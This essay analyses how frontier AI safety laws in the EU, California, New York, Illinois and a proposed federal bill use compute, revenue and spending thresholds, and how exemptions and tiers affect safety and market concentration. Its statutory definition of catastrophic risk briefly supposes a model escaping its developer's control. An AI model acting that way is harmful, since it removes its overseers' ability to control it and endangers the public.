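# Size-neutral and threshold-based AI safety obligations and their effects on market structure

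## Which developers frontier AI laws cover

Frontier AI laws put safety and transparency duties on the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union adopted the first large one in 2024. California followed in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026, and a federal bill has been before the United States Congress since July 2026. The American texts use nearly identical wording to define the catastrophic risks they are meant to prevent. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. It might do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious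 crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

Each of these laws also has to define which developers it covers. Lawmakers have set thresholds for computing power, revenue and (in the federal bill) research spending, instead of covering everyone who builds a dangerous model. Developers below the thresholds have lighter duties or none. The choice of thresholds affects safety, because the law doesn't cover a dangerous model from an exempt developer. It also affects competition, because a duty that costs every firm about the same is the greatest burden on the smallest. A law without exemptions may therefore leave the market to a few large companies.

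### Compute, compliance cost and concentration

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Engineers estimate it as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^25 FLOP. This is nine times the European threshold of 10^25 and just below the American threshold of 10^26.

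A fixed compute threshold covers more models as computing gets cheaper. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring on the newest of the state laws, reported that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 FLOP and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. "Frontier developer" ordinarily means a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability, but the American statutes use the term for anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP. If those projections hold, many such developers will be well behind the frontier by the end of the decade.

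Some compliance costs are fixed, while others grow with the number of users. Writing a safety framework or hiring an auditor costs roughly the same whether a model has ten thousand users or a hundred million, but following up reports of misuse costs more as the number of users grows. A hypothetical law with a fixed cost of $2 million a year would take 20 percent of the revenue of a developer with $10 million in revenue, and 0.02 percent for a developer with $10 billion.

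Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. If four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000, on a scale where a monopoly scores 10,000. The US antitrust agencies' 2023 Merger Guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. If a fixed cost drives out the smallest firm and the other three divide its customers in proportion to their size, their shares become 44.4, 33.3 and 22.2 percent, and the index rises to about 3,580. The worry about uniform duties is that their fixed costs could raise concentration in this way. The index does not measure the risk created by an exemption, which is that the small firm stays in the market and sells a model that nobody had to test.

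The usual compromise is tiering, in which a law imposes light duties on smaller firms and heavier ones on larger firms. All three American state laws have two tiers, and the federal bill has three.

### Two meanings of "size-neutral"

"Size-neutral" can mean that a rule ignores the size of the firm, so it binds a ten-person laboratory and a trillion-dollar company alike. It can also mean that a rule ignores the size of the model, so it binds the developer of any model with a specified dangerous capability, however little computation went into it. A compute threshold is size-neutral only in the first sense. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP applies equally to small and large firms whose models reach it, and exempts any firm whose largest model used 9 × 10^25 FLOP, whatever that model can do.

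Because market structure concerns firms, "size-neutral" is better defined by the size of the firm. A size-neutral duty applies equally to developers of any revenue, headcount or budget, though it may still depend on what the model can do. A threshold duty applies only above a stated level of some measured quantity, called the trigger. A duty can be both, such as one that applies to everyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 FLOP.

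Compute thresholds are not fully size-neutral in practice, because training runs above 10^26 FLOP cost tens of millions of dollars or more. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) notes that New York's law at first paired the 10^26 threshold with a compute cost above $100 million. A compute threshold therefore excludes most small firms without explicitly exempting them. But it treats a rich developer the same as one that has just spent everything it raised, so legislatures that want to exempt the second kind add a revenue threshold.

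### What each regime requires

The five regimes, tier by tier, are as follows. Each higher tier carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Regime and tier | Whom it covers | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Any provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market | Technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, copyright policy, summary of training data; lighter for open-source models | August 2025 |
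| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Models with high-impact capabilities; the Act presumes these above 10^25 FLOP, and the provider can contest the classification | Model evaluation and adversarial testing, risk mitigation, serious-incident reports, cybersecurity | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53, frontier developer | More than 10^26 FLOP | Basic transparency report, critical incidents within 15 days, no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | January 2026 |
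| California SB 53, large frontier developer | Also more than $500 million revenue in the preceding calendar year | Published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, frontier developer | More than 10^26 FLOP; academic research at the state's accredited universities exempt | As California, but incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
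| New York RAISE Act, large frontier developer | Also more than $500 million revenue | As California's large tier, plus an ownership disclosure every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, frontier developer | More than 10^26 FLOP | As New York | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, large frontier developer | Also more than $500 million revenue | As California's large tier, plus a yearly disclosure, a fee and an independent audit | Disclosure January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |
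| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | More than 10^26 FLOP | Transparency report, incidents within 72 hours, exposure to emergency orders | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act, large | Also, over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Published framework, yearly compliance audit, registration and fee, quarterly risk summaries | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | Also, over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier, with reports at least every six months | Bill |

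The European AI Act bases its systemic-risk category on capability and uses training compute as evidence of it. Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that it does once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include benchmark results and reach. The Act presumes wide reach at 10,000 registered business users in the Union. Of the five regimes, this one is the closest to being neutral about model size, because small models have no guaranteed exemption.

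The EU AI Act's systemic-risk duties apply to providers regardless of revenue, and the Act makes only minor allowances for small firms. Under Recital 109, small and medium-sized enterprises should have simplified ways to comply, and under Article 56, reporting commitments in codes of practice should reflect the size of the participants. Article 99 caps fines at the lower of two amounts for small firms and the higher for larger ones. But fines for providers of general-purpose models fall under Article 101, which, as adopted in 2024, had no such discount. The maximum under that article is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a startup with €5 million in annual turnover could be fined up to three times that turnover.

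In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would extend several small-firm reliefs to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the official definition of a small or medium-sized firm but have fewer than 750 employees. The proposal left the 10^25 threshold unchanged. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Its best-known change postpones the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties apply to particular uses of AI and are separate from the duties for general-purpose models.

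California, New York and Illinois now use the same two thresholds, 10^26 FLOP and $500 million of annual revenue, and all three count affiliates' revenue. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold has few duties. Before releasing a model, it must publish a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and output types the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. None of the three statutes requires it to assess whether the model poses such a risk. That assessment is part of the safety framework, which only large frontier developers have to write.

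Smaller frontier developers face no civil penalty for breaching even these light duties. The penalty clause in the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the attorney general sue only where "a large frontier developer" fails to publish a document, report an incident or follow its own framework, and California's clause has the same limit. The incident-reporting duty is formally size-neutral above 10^26 FLOP, but a small developer that ignores it in either state faces mostly reputational consequences.

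In its findings, the California Legislature lists "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" as an aim. But it concedes that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

New York adopted the California design by amending its RAISE Act. The governor signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with a revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first offense and $3 million for each later one. A laboratory with almost no sales that spent $150 million on a single training run would have met the original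 test, but it has only the light duties under the amended one.

Illinois copied most of this and added an audit requirement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year from 2028. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Much of the audit's cost is likely to be fixed, and only firms above the revenue threshold have to pay it.

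### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the federal bill, H.R. 9925, as a stand-alone measure drawn from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Secondary accounts disagree about the revenue figure in that draft. They also leave unclear whether the new bill covers developers that meet either the revenue test or the spending test, or only those that meet both.

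The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a large frontier developer as one that, over the preceding 36 months, "both" had gross revenues above $50 million "and" incurred at least $1 billion in AI-related development expenditures. A very large frontier developer must also meet both tests, but with thresholds of $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in expenditures. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, has "plus" where the bill has "and". It also corrects a misprint in the compute threshold, which the bill gives as "10✖26" operations, literally 260, and the summary gives as 10^26.

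The federal bill's revenue floor for large developers, $50 million over three years, is less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of the state revenue threshold. The federal large tier therefore depends almost entirely on spending. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, defended that choice in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, arguing that it confines the bill to "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". Each large tier can include developers that the other excludes. A laboratory with heavy spending and modest sales can be large under the bill but not in California. A firm with $600 million of annual revenue that trains one model above 10^26 FLOP on a three-year AI budget of $700 million is large in California but falls in the bill's lowest tier.

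The tiers differ in what an outsider checks. For a large developer, an auditor checks each year whether the company followed its own framework. For a very large one, a government-licensed verification organization also judges whether the framework is good enough, under a standard that requires the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The lowest tier carries heavier penalties than its state counterparts, since any frontier developer that breaks the transparency and reporting rules risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The most nearly size-neutral part of the bill is an emergency power that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend any frontier developer's work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, regardless of the company's revenue or spending.

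The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause, which would displace state law, covers far more developers than the bill's duties do. Section 9 bars states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. It defines an AI developer as any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model, with no minimum compute threshold. A company that trains at 5 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore have no duties under the Act, and no state could pass a new catastrophic-risk reporting law aimed at developers like it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the clause as matching preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies. That description is fair as to subject matter, but not as to which firms are affected.

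All these thresholds can be changed, some more easily than others. The European Commission can amend its compute threshold by delegated act. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from January 2027, but the legislature would have to enact them. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years and could raise them by regulation, but not lower them. If models below 10^26 FLOP turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

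### Three invented developers

Alder is a startup of 60 people. Over three years it has spent $1.2 billion of investors' money on AI development and earned $12 million in revenue, and it has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. In Europe it has the full systemic-risk duties unless it persuades the Commission that its model is an exception. In California, New York and Illinois it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it publishes a short transparency report and reports incidents. Under the FRONTIER Act it meets the spending test but not the revenue test, so it falls in the lowest tier. If meeting either test were enough, Alder would need a safety framework and a yearly audit. It will need them anyway once its revenue over 36 months passes $50 million, long before it reaches the states' revenue threshold for large developers. If a larger company controls Alder, its status under the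 American texts changes immediately, because they all count affiliates together.

Brunel is an established corporation with $40 billion of annual revenue and $12 billion of AI spending over three years. Its one general-purpose model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. No American regime in the table places a duty on Brunel, because revenue and spending matter only for developers that have crossed the compute threshold, and it has not. In Europe it owes the documentation and copyright duties that apply to any provider of a general-purpose model. If Brunel trained a successor with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the European presumption of systemic risk would apply, but the American laws still would not. Above 10^26 FLOP, it would enter the top tier of every regime in a single step.

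Corvid, which has ten employees and $3 million of revenue, is the hard case. It downloads an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, then uses another 10^23 FLOP to fine-tune it, which means training it further for a special purpose. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines offer a workable answer by generally treating a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Corvid's fine-tuning uses 0.05%, so Corvid would not normally count as a new provider.

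The four American texts are less clear. They all count the original training run together with later fine-tuning, so Corvid's modified version is arguably a frontier model itself. Whether Corvid is a frontier developer depends on how each text defines the term. California and New York define one as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold, and Corvid has used a thousandth of that amount. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act omit those words and cover whoever trains a frontier model "using" the specified computing power, which could be read either way for a company that inherited nearly all of it. I think the narrower reading, which excludes Corvid, is likelier for Illinois, because Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the act as modeled substantially on its two predecessors.

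Even on the wider reading, Corvid would owe only the lowest tier's duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order against a model also applies by default to versions that anyone makes by modifying its weights, and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But the order binds the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them, so it could cover the model of an independent fine-tuner like Corvid without clearly binding Corvid itself.

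### Enforcement and preemption in December 2026

Only some of these laws are in effect. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, though the Illinois framework and audit duties start a year later. Attorneys general enforce the state laws. Latham & Watkins report that penalties in Illinois, as in New York, run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Federal preemption is still only a proposal. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft that Representatives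 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. The preemption clause in their July bill, the FRONTIER Act, has no end date. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the AI bills approved by committees over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. Unless Congress passes the FRONTIER Act first, it lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

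## The case for exempting smaller developers

California, New York and Illinois all exempt frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue from writing a safety framework. Politicians often defend such exemptions as help for small business, but there is also an economic argument that doesn't depend on favoring startups. A safety rule is worth applying to a company only if the harm it prevents outweighs its cost, and a rule that is good overall may not meet that test for a small enough company.

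### The break-even size

In *Does Size Matter?* (2004), the legal scholar Steven Bradford turned this argument into a simple, general model of regulation. He assumes that a rule does more good than harm when it covers every firm, and asks whether exempting some firms would be better still.

Most rules, including the AI laws, impose some fixed costs. A company that sells securities has to prepare much the same disclosure document whether it raises $1 million or $100 million, though printing and sending it costs more when there are more investors. Bradford argues that the benefits of regulation, by contrast, are "almost completely variable". Disclosure protects more money in a large offering than in a small one, and a minimum wage does more good at a firm with a thousand workers than at a firm with five.

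Let F be the fixed cost, v the variable cost per unit of output, b the benefit per unit and q the firm's output. The rule costs F + vq and produces a benefit of bq, so it does more harm than good when F + vq > bq. Subtracting vq from both sides gives F > (b − v)q, and dividing by b − v gives the break-even condition:

q < F/(b − v)

Firms with output below this threshold should be exempt. The formula works only if b, the benefit from each extra unit of output, is greater than v, the cost it adds. Otherwise the rule isn't worth having for firms of any size.

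Suppose an AI safety rule costs every developer $2 million a year plus $1 per user, and prevents $5 of harm per user. The net benefit is $4 per user before the fixed cost, so the rule breaks even at 500,000 users. A developer with 100,000 users would spend $2.1 million to prevent $500,000 of harm, while one with 2 million users would spend $4 million to prevent $10 million.

The break-even size falls in proportion to the fixed cost, F. If F drops to $200,000, the cutoff drops to 50,000 users, and the developer with 100,000 users should now be covered, because it would spend $300,000 to prevent $500,000 of harm. Bradford mentions that fixed costs can fall when an outside contractor designs a compliance system once and spreads the cost over many clients, as firms selling standardized pension plans to small employers have done. If auditors and consultants start selling standard safety frameworks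 for AI models, a threshold that was right when each developer had to write its own will be too high.

Exemptions also cost money to run, because the regulator has to check who qualifies and firms have to work out whether they do. If this costs $200,000 for each exempt developer, the cutoff in the first example falls from 500,000 users to ($2 million − $200,000)/$4, or 450,000. If it costs more than F, no exemption is worthwhile. After counting these costs, Bradford concludes only that some small-business exemptions are efficient and others are not.

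Bradford's model gives no weight to the survival of small firms. If a rule would cost a startup $3 million and prevent $4 million of harm, he would apply it even if the startup then closed. He also allows for mergers. Suppose that five small firms would each spend 100 to comply with a rule that produces a benefit of 90 at each of them. Exempting them looks right. But if they could merge for 50, and the merged firm could comply for 350, the rule would cost 400 in total and produce a benefit of 450. Bradford counts any loss of competition as part of the cost of merging, and in AI that loss could change the result. If losing four independent developers costs the public more than the remaining net benefit of 50, the exemption is better.

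### Lighter duties instead of none

A legislature can also give small firms a lighter version of the rule. In *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, Brock and Evans (1985) modeled a regulator that taxes firms for the harm they cause, with collection costs for both the firm and the regulator. They found that when compliance is proportionately cheaper for large firms, tiered rules can "under certain circumstances" be Pareto-superior to uniform ones, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses.

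The example above shows why several tiers of duties can work better than a single exemption. Suppose there is also a light duty, such as reporting incidents and writing a short risk assessment. It costs $200,000 plus $0.50 per user and prevents $2.50 of harm per user, so it breaks even at $200,000/$2, or 100,000 users. The full rule has an extra fixed cost of $1.8 million and an extra net benefit of $2 per user, so it is better above 900,000 users. The best policy is therefore no duty below 100,000 users, the light duty from there to 900,000, and the full rule above that. At 500,000 users, the full rule and a complete exemption both have a net benefit of zero, while the light duty has a net benefit of $800,000. As Bradford points out, even the light duty isn't worth its fixed cost below a certain size.

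Lighter duties for small firms are also safer than full exemptions when the right threshold is uncertain. The Australian Productivity Commission's *Reducing the Regulatory Burden* gives the example of payroll tax in New South Wales, which exempted firms with payrolls below $600,000. Changing the assumed social return on government spending by about 1.3 percentage points would move the right threshold to $500,000. Because governments are likely to set the threshold in the wrong place, the Commission suggests that they may do better to lighten requirements for small firms than to remove them.

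The Commission also used a hypothetical example in which small firms produce 30 percent of an industry's output under a uniform rule. Each unit they produce brings $10 of regulatory benefit but costs them $11 in compliance and the regulator $0.50, a net loss of $1.50. Each unit from large firms yields a net gain of $7.75. A lighter duty on small firms reduces the benefit to $7 and their compliance cost to $6, which turns the loss into a small gain. A very light duty still costs them $3 but leaves only $1 of benefit. The table shows the average net benefit per unit across the industry, after deductions for lobbying and for distortions such as weaker competition.

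| Market in the Productivity Commission's example | Uniform rule | Lighter duty for small firms | Very light duty for small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform rule weakens competition | $3.98 | $4.33 | $1.22 |
| Small and large firms sell close substitutes | $4.48 | $4.68, or $4.43 if customers switch more readily | $3.53 |
| Small and large firms hardly compete | $3.98 | $5.00 | $4.13 |

The lighter duty helps most where small and large firms serve different customers. Where they sell similar products, it shifts business toward the small firms, whose output brings less regulatory benefit, and if enough customers switch, it does worse than the uniform rule. AI developers often compete for the same customers, so the second row is probably closest to their market, and the gain from tiering there is small at best. If a uniform rule would also leave only a few large developers, the first row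 becomes relevant and the gain is larger.

The lowest tier of the American state laws could have the same problem as the very light duty. If hardly anyone uses the reports that tier requires, small developers will spend money on compliance that does very little for safety.

More tiers can also make it easier for firms to grow. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition* recommends several tiers of "small", so that burdens do not rise before a firm is big enough to carry them. Mid-sized American firms, with around 500 employees, already spend more per employee on compliance than small or large ones, according to Fortune (2024). But every threshold gives firms a reason to stay below it. Douglas and Land Pejoska, in *Regulation and small business*, accept that tiering can raise the net benefit of regulation but warn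 that it can discourage small firms from growing. Brock and Evans, quoted by the Productivity Commission, call it "a delicate question" whether tiered rules are better in practice.

### A regulator with few experts

Supervision has fixed costs as well. An inspector has to learn how a company works before judging whether it obeys the law, and this doesn't take proportionally longer for a company with more output. The Productivity Commission suggests that it may therefore make sense for regulators to check large firms more often, since each inspection covers more of the industry.

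Dharmapala, Slemrod and Wilson (2011), in *Tax policy and the missing middle*, modeled a government that pays a fixed administrative cost for each firm it taxes. They found that exempting a sizable number of small firms can be the best policy, even though some larger firms will shrink to qualify. Their paper is about tax, though they consider some of the results relevant to regulation. A government can gain a lot from such an exemption when a few firms remit most of the tax. In Kenya, according to a report they cite, 0.4 percent of business taxpayers remitted 61 percent of the revenue.

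Suppose an AI regulator employs 12 specialists, and reviewing one developer takes two of them three months. The office can do 24 reviews a year. If the law covers eight large developers, the office can review each three times a year. If the law covers 48 developers of all sizes, the office can review each only once every two years, and a serious problem at the largest company could go unnoticed for that long. Covering more developers may therefore make the public less safe if the additional ones are much less dangerous.

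Money alone may not solve this. In the model of Dharmapala and colleagues, a government that taxes every firm in an industry should charge each one a fee equal to the cost of administering its tax. But extending a fee like New York's to small developers would raise F, the cost the exemption is meant to spare them. Even with enough money, it takes time to train people who can judge whether a model's biological or cyber safeguards work.

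The argument is weaker where private firms conduct the audits, as they will in Illinois and would under the FRONTIER Act. Extending these audits to smaller developers would take less government staff time, although the auditors would need scarce experts of their own.

### The argument in AI policy

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in startups and so stands to gain from exemptions, has argued for them mainly on competition grounds. In a May 2025 post for the firm, *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault argued that without exemptions, startups would have to divert money and staff from their products to compliance, leaving a more concentrated market with fewer choices for consumers. The firm prefers a revenue threshold because a startup may spend heavily on training long before it has much income.

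This argument differs from Bradford's, which treats the effect on small firms' ability to compete as secondary. It is a good argument if compliance would drive out developers that keep prices down or offer something different. But Appenzeller and Perault do not estimate what compliance would cost, and that cost limits how high an exemption threshold can reasonably be. They say a Texas proposal with a revenue threshold of $100 billion, 200 times the current state threshold, would probably still separate startups from larger companies. A fixed cost of $2 million would be 0.002 percent of that revenue. Concern about fixed costs can justify exempting a developer with $10 million in revenue, but it is hard to see how it could justify exempting one with $50 billion.

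In September 2024, California's governor asked a group of academics for advice on frontier AI. Their response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), gives more qualified support for exempting smaller developers. It describes two uses of thresholds. They can spare some firms burdensome compliance, as American labor law does for businesses with less than $500,000 in revenue. They can also direct a regulator's attention to the firms that most need it, as banking law does for banks with at least $250 billion in assets. The report finds that an exemption based on headcount or revenue "may be appropriate" if a legislature wants to encourage new startups.

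The same report nonetheless calls generic thresholds based on developer size "generally undesirable" for AI at present. Bommasani and colleagues point out that small organizations, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build influential and potentially risky models. They advise choosing a threshold that fits the law's purpose. That advice supports a revenue exemption in a law meant to help startups, but much less clearly in one meant to prevent catastrophes.

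Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has defended exemptions on other grounds. *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) reports that he wants to avoid collateral damage by exempting smaller companies "unlikely to produce frontier models", and that he cites the California and New York laws as examples. In Bradford's terms, this is a claim that b is close to zero, because even a cheap rule would prevent little harm if these companies' models can't do much. Anthropic is a large developer, so the exemption helps its smaller rivals, which makes his support more credible than a startup investor's. But his reasoning fits companies that train small models better than it fits the states' revenue test, which matters only for developers that have already passed 10^26 FLOP.

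### Costs that reach exempt startups

As Frazier notes, startups dispute that revenue exemptions spare them higher compliance costs. A law could impose costs on exempt companies in several ways. A large developer that builds a startup's model into its product may need information about the model for its own risk assessment, and can require it in the contract. A bank or hospital that receives a safety framework from its large suppliers may ask its small suppliers for one too.

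Investors may make similar demands. A venture fund invests in a startup hoping it will become very large, so the fund has reason to ask how the startup would comply once it crossed the threshold. A buyer has reason to ask too, because affiliates' revenue counts toward the threshold, and a startup that has trained a frontier model loses its exemption as soon as a large company acquires it. A founder who hopes to sell may therefore write a safety framework years before any law requires it.

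Supporters of the exemption reply that answering customers' safety questions usually costs a startup much less than being covered by the law would. A startup can negotiate with a customer, charge more for the extra paperwork or turn down the contract, but it can't do any of these with a statute. Breaking a promise to a customer may lead to a lawsuit, but not to a civil penalty of $1 million. Many customers would also ask about safety without a law, so the exemption doesn't cause all of this spending.

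Costs that depend on future growth are smaller still, because they are distant and uncertain. Suppose a startup has a one in ten chance of crossing the threshold in five years and would then have to pay $2 million a year. If investors discount future costs at 20 percent a year, the first year's payment is equivalent to about $800,000 today if it is certain, and about $80,000 given the one in ten chance. A startup covered now would pay the full $2 million this year.

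The complaint is stronger when a company is close to the threshold. Alder, the invented startup from the previous section, is far from the states' revenue threshold, so its investors have little reason to insist on a framework yet. But a successful product could take it past the FRONTIER Act's much lower revenue floor within a year, so for a company like Alder the exemption mostly postpones the cost of complying.

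### The assumption that harm grows with size

All of this assumes that a smaller developer can do less harm. The law professor Richard Pierce had argued that small businesses cause more than their share of the harm that regulation is meant to prevent, while populists such as Ralph Nader blamed big business. Bradford replied that an exemption is justified on either view. Even if small firms do more harm per unit of output, a firm with almost no output does almost no harm, but regulating it still has a fixed cost. Which view is right affects how large the exemption should be.

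For some dangers from AI, it is reasonable to assume that smaller developers pose less risk. If one user in ten million wants help with a mass killing, a model with 100 million users will have about ten such users, and a model with 100,000 users will probably have none. A fault that deletes customers' files does more damage when there are more customers. Companies with more revenue can also usually afford to train more capable models.

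But Bradford's reply works only if the possible harm falls toward zero as the developer gets smaller. If a company with very few customers can build a model that enables a catastrophe, the benefit of regulating a developer may exceed the fixed cost, whatever the developer's size. This is the main objection of those who want the same duties for every developer.

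## The case for the same duties for every developer

In Bradford's formula, the benefit of a rule is proportional to output. But a single attacker could cause a catastrophe with a small developer's model, and California's definition of catastrophic risk sets the same minimum harm for a startup as for Google.

Attackers may also seek out small developers. An attacker stopped by a large developer's safeguards can try a smaller developer's model next, and is more likely to succeed there if only the large developer had to assess the risk. The estimate that one user in ten million wants help with a mass killing may therefore be too low for small developers, because it is based on such people being spread evenly across all models.

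### The break-even size when harm is fixed

Suppose a safety rule prevents two kinds of harm. As before, it prevents b of ordinary harm per user. It also makes a catastrophe less likely, and the value of this, B, is the reduction in the yearly probability multiplied by the damage. B doesn't depend on the number of users. With a fixed cost of F, a variable cost of v per user and q users, the rule does more harm than good only if F + vq > B + bq. The developers to exempt are therefore those with

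q < (F − B)/(b − v)

If B is at least as large as F, no developer is small enough to exempt. The table uses the earlier example, in which the rule costs $2 million plus $1 per user and prevents $5 of ordinary harm per user. It adds a possible disaster that would cost $1 billion.

| Reduction in the yearly chance of the disaster | Value of the reduction (B) | Exempt developers with fewer than |
|---|---|---|
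| None | $0 | 500,000 users |
| 1 in 2,000 | $500,000 | 375,000 users |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | 250,000 users |
| 1 in 500 | $2 million | No exemption |

For a disaster costing $100 billion, reducing the probability by 1 in 50,000 would be enough to justify removing the exemption. Nobody can measure probabilities this small, so neither side can prove which row of the table is right.

B also varies among small developers. If a model can't help anyone cause a catastrophe, B is zero and Bradford's original formula applies. If only one small developer in a hundred has a dangerous model, and the legislature can't tell which one, the average B is a hundredth of what it would be if they all had one. The calculation therefore supports equal duties for developers of comparably dangerous models, but not for everyone who trains a model. A developer's revenue is relevant to B only if it helps predict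 how dangerous the model is.

### Harm that moves to exempt firms

Bradford's formula takes each firm's output as given, but an exemption changes how much firms produce and which firms stay in business. Kaplow (2017) models these responses in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*. In the model, firms differ in productivity, and the government can observe their output but not their productivity. All firms sell at the same fixed price, p. A firm is exempt if its output is no higher than a cutoff, E. Each unit of output harms outsiders by H if the firm is exempt and by a smaller amount, h, if it is regulated. Compliance costs each regulated firm K plus k per unit.

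A firm that ignores the harm it causes expands until the cost of one more unit equals the price, p. The best output for society is lower, where that cost equals p minus the harm from that unit. Exempt firms therefore produce too much, and a rule can do some good just by making them produce less.

With an intermediate output cutoff, E, firms fall into three groups. The most productive stay above E and comply. Firms in the middle produce exactly E, and some of them have reduced their output to do so. The least productive stay below E, and many would have closed if the rule had applied to everyone.

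Raising the cutoff slightly has two effects on welfare:

- Some regulated firms cut their output from Q to E to become exempt. Each one changes welfare by hQ − HE, the harm it used to cause minus the harm it causes now.
- Firms already at the cutoff produce a little more. Each extra unit changes welfare by p − c − H, where c is the cost of making it.

Suppose a regulated firm makes 100 units that do $1 of harm each, but would cut output to 40 to escape the rule. If exempt units do $5 of harm each, total harm rises from $100 to $200. If they do $2 each, it falls to $80, so it can be good when firms shrink to avoid a rule.

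Compliance costs don't appear in either effect. A firm that is indifferent between shrinking and staying large would save as much in compliance costs by shrinking as it would lose in profit from selling less. The saving and the loss also cancel out for society, so only the change in harm is left. Compliance costs still matter indirectly, because they determine which firms are at that point of indifference.

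Contrary to the usual argument for exemptions, Kaplow concludes that higher compliance costs don't necessarily justify a higher cutoff, and that having no exemption can be best however expensive compliance is. This is the case if exempt output is harmful enough and regulated output is safe enough, because an exemption would then keep firms in business whose products do more harm than they are worth. If exempt output is less harmful, some exemption can be best.

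Kaplow's model leaves out much of what worries defenders of AI startups. He sets aside competition policy and the difficulty of raising capital, and he holds the price fixed, so consumers don't pay more when firms close. He also assumes, as Bradford did, that harm grows with output. The case against an exemption would be stronger if a tiny developer could cause a catastrophe, and weaker if the duties reduced competition.

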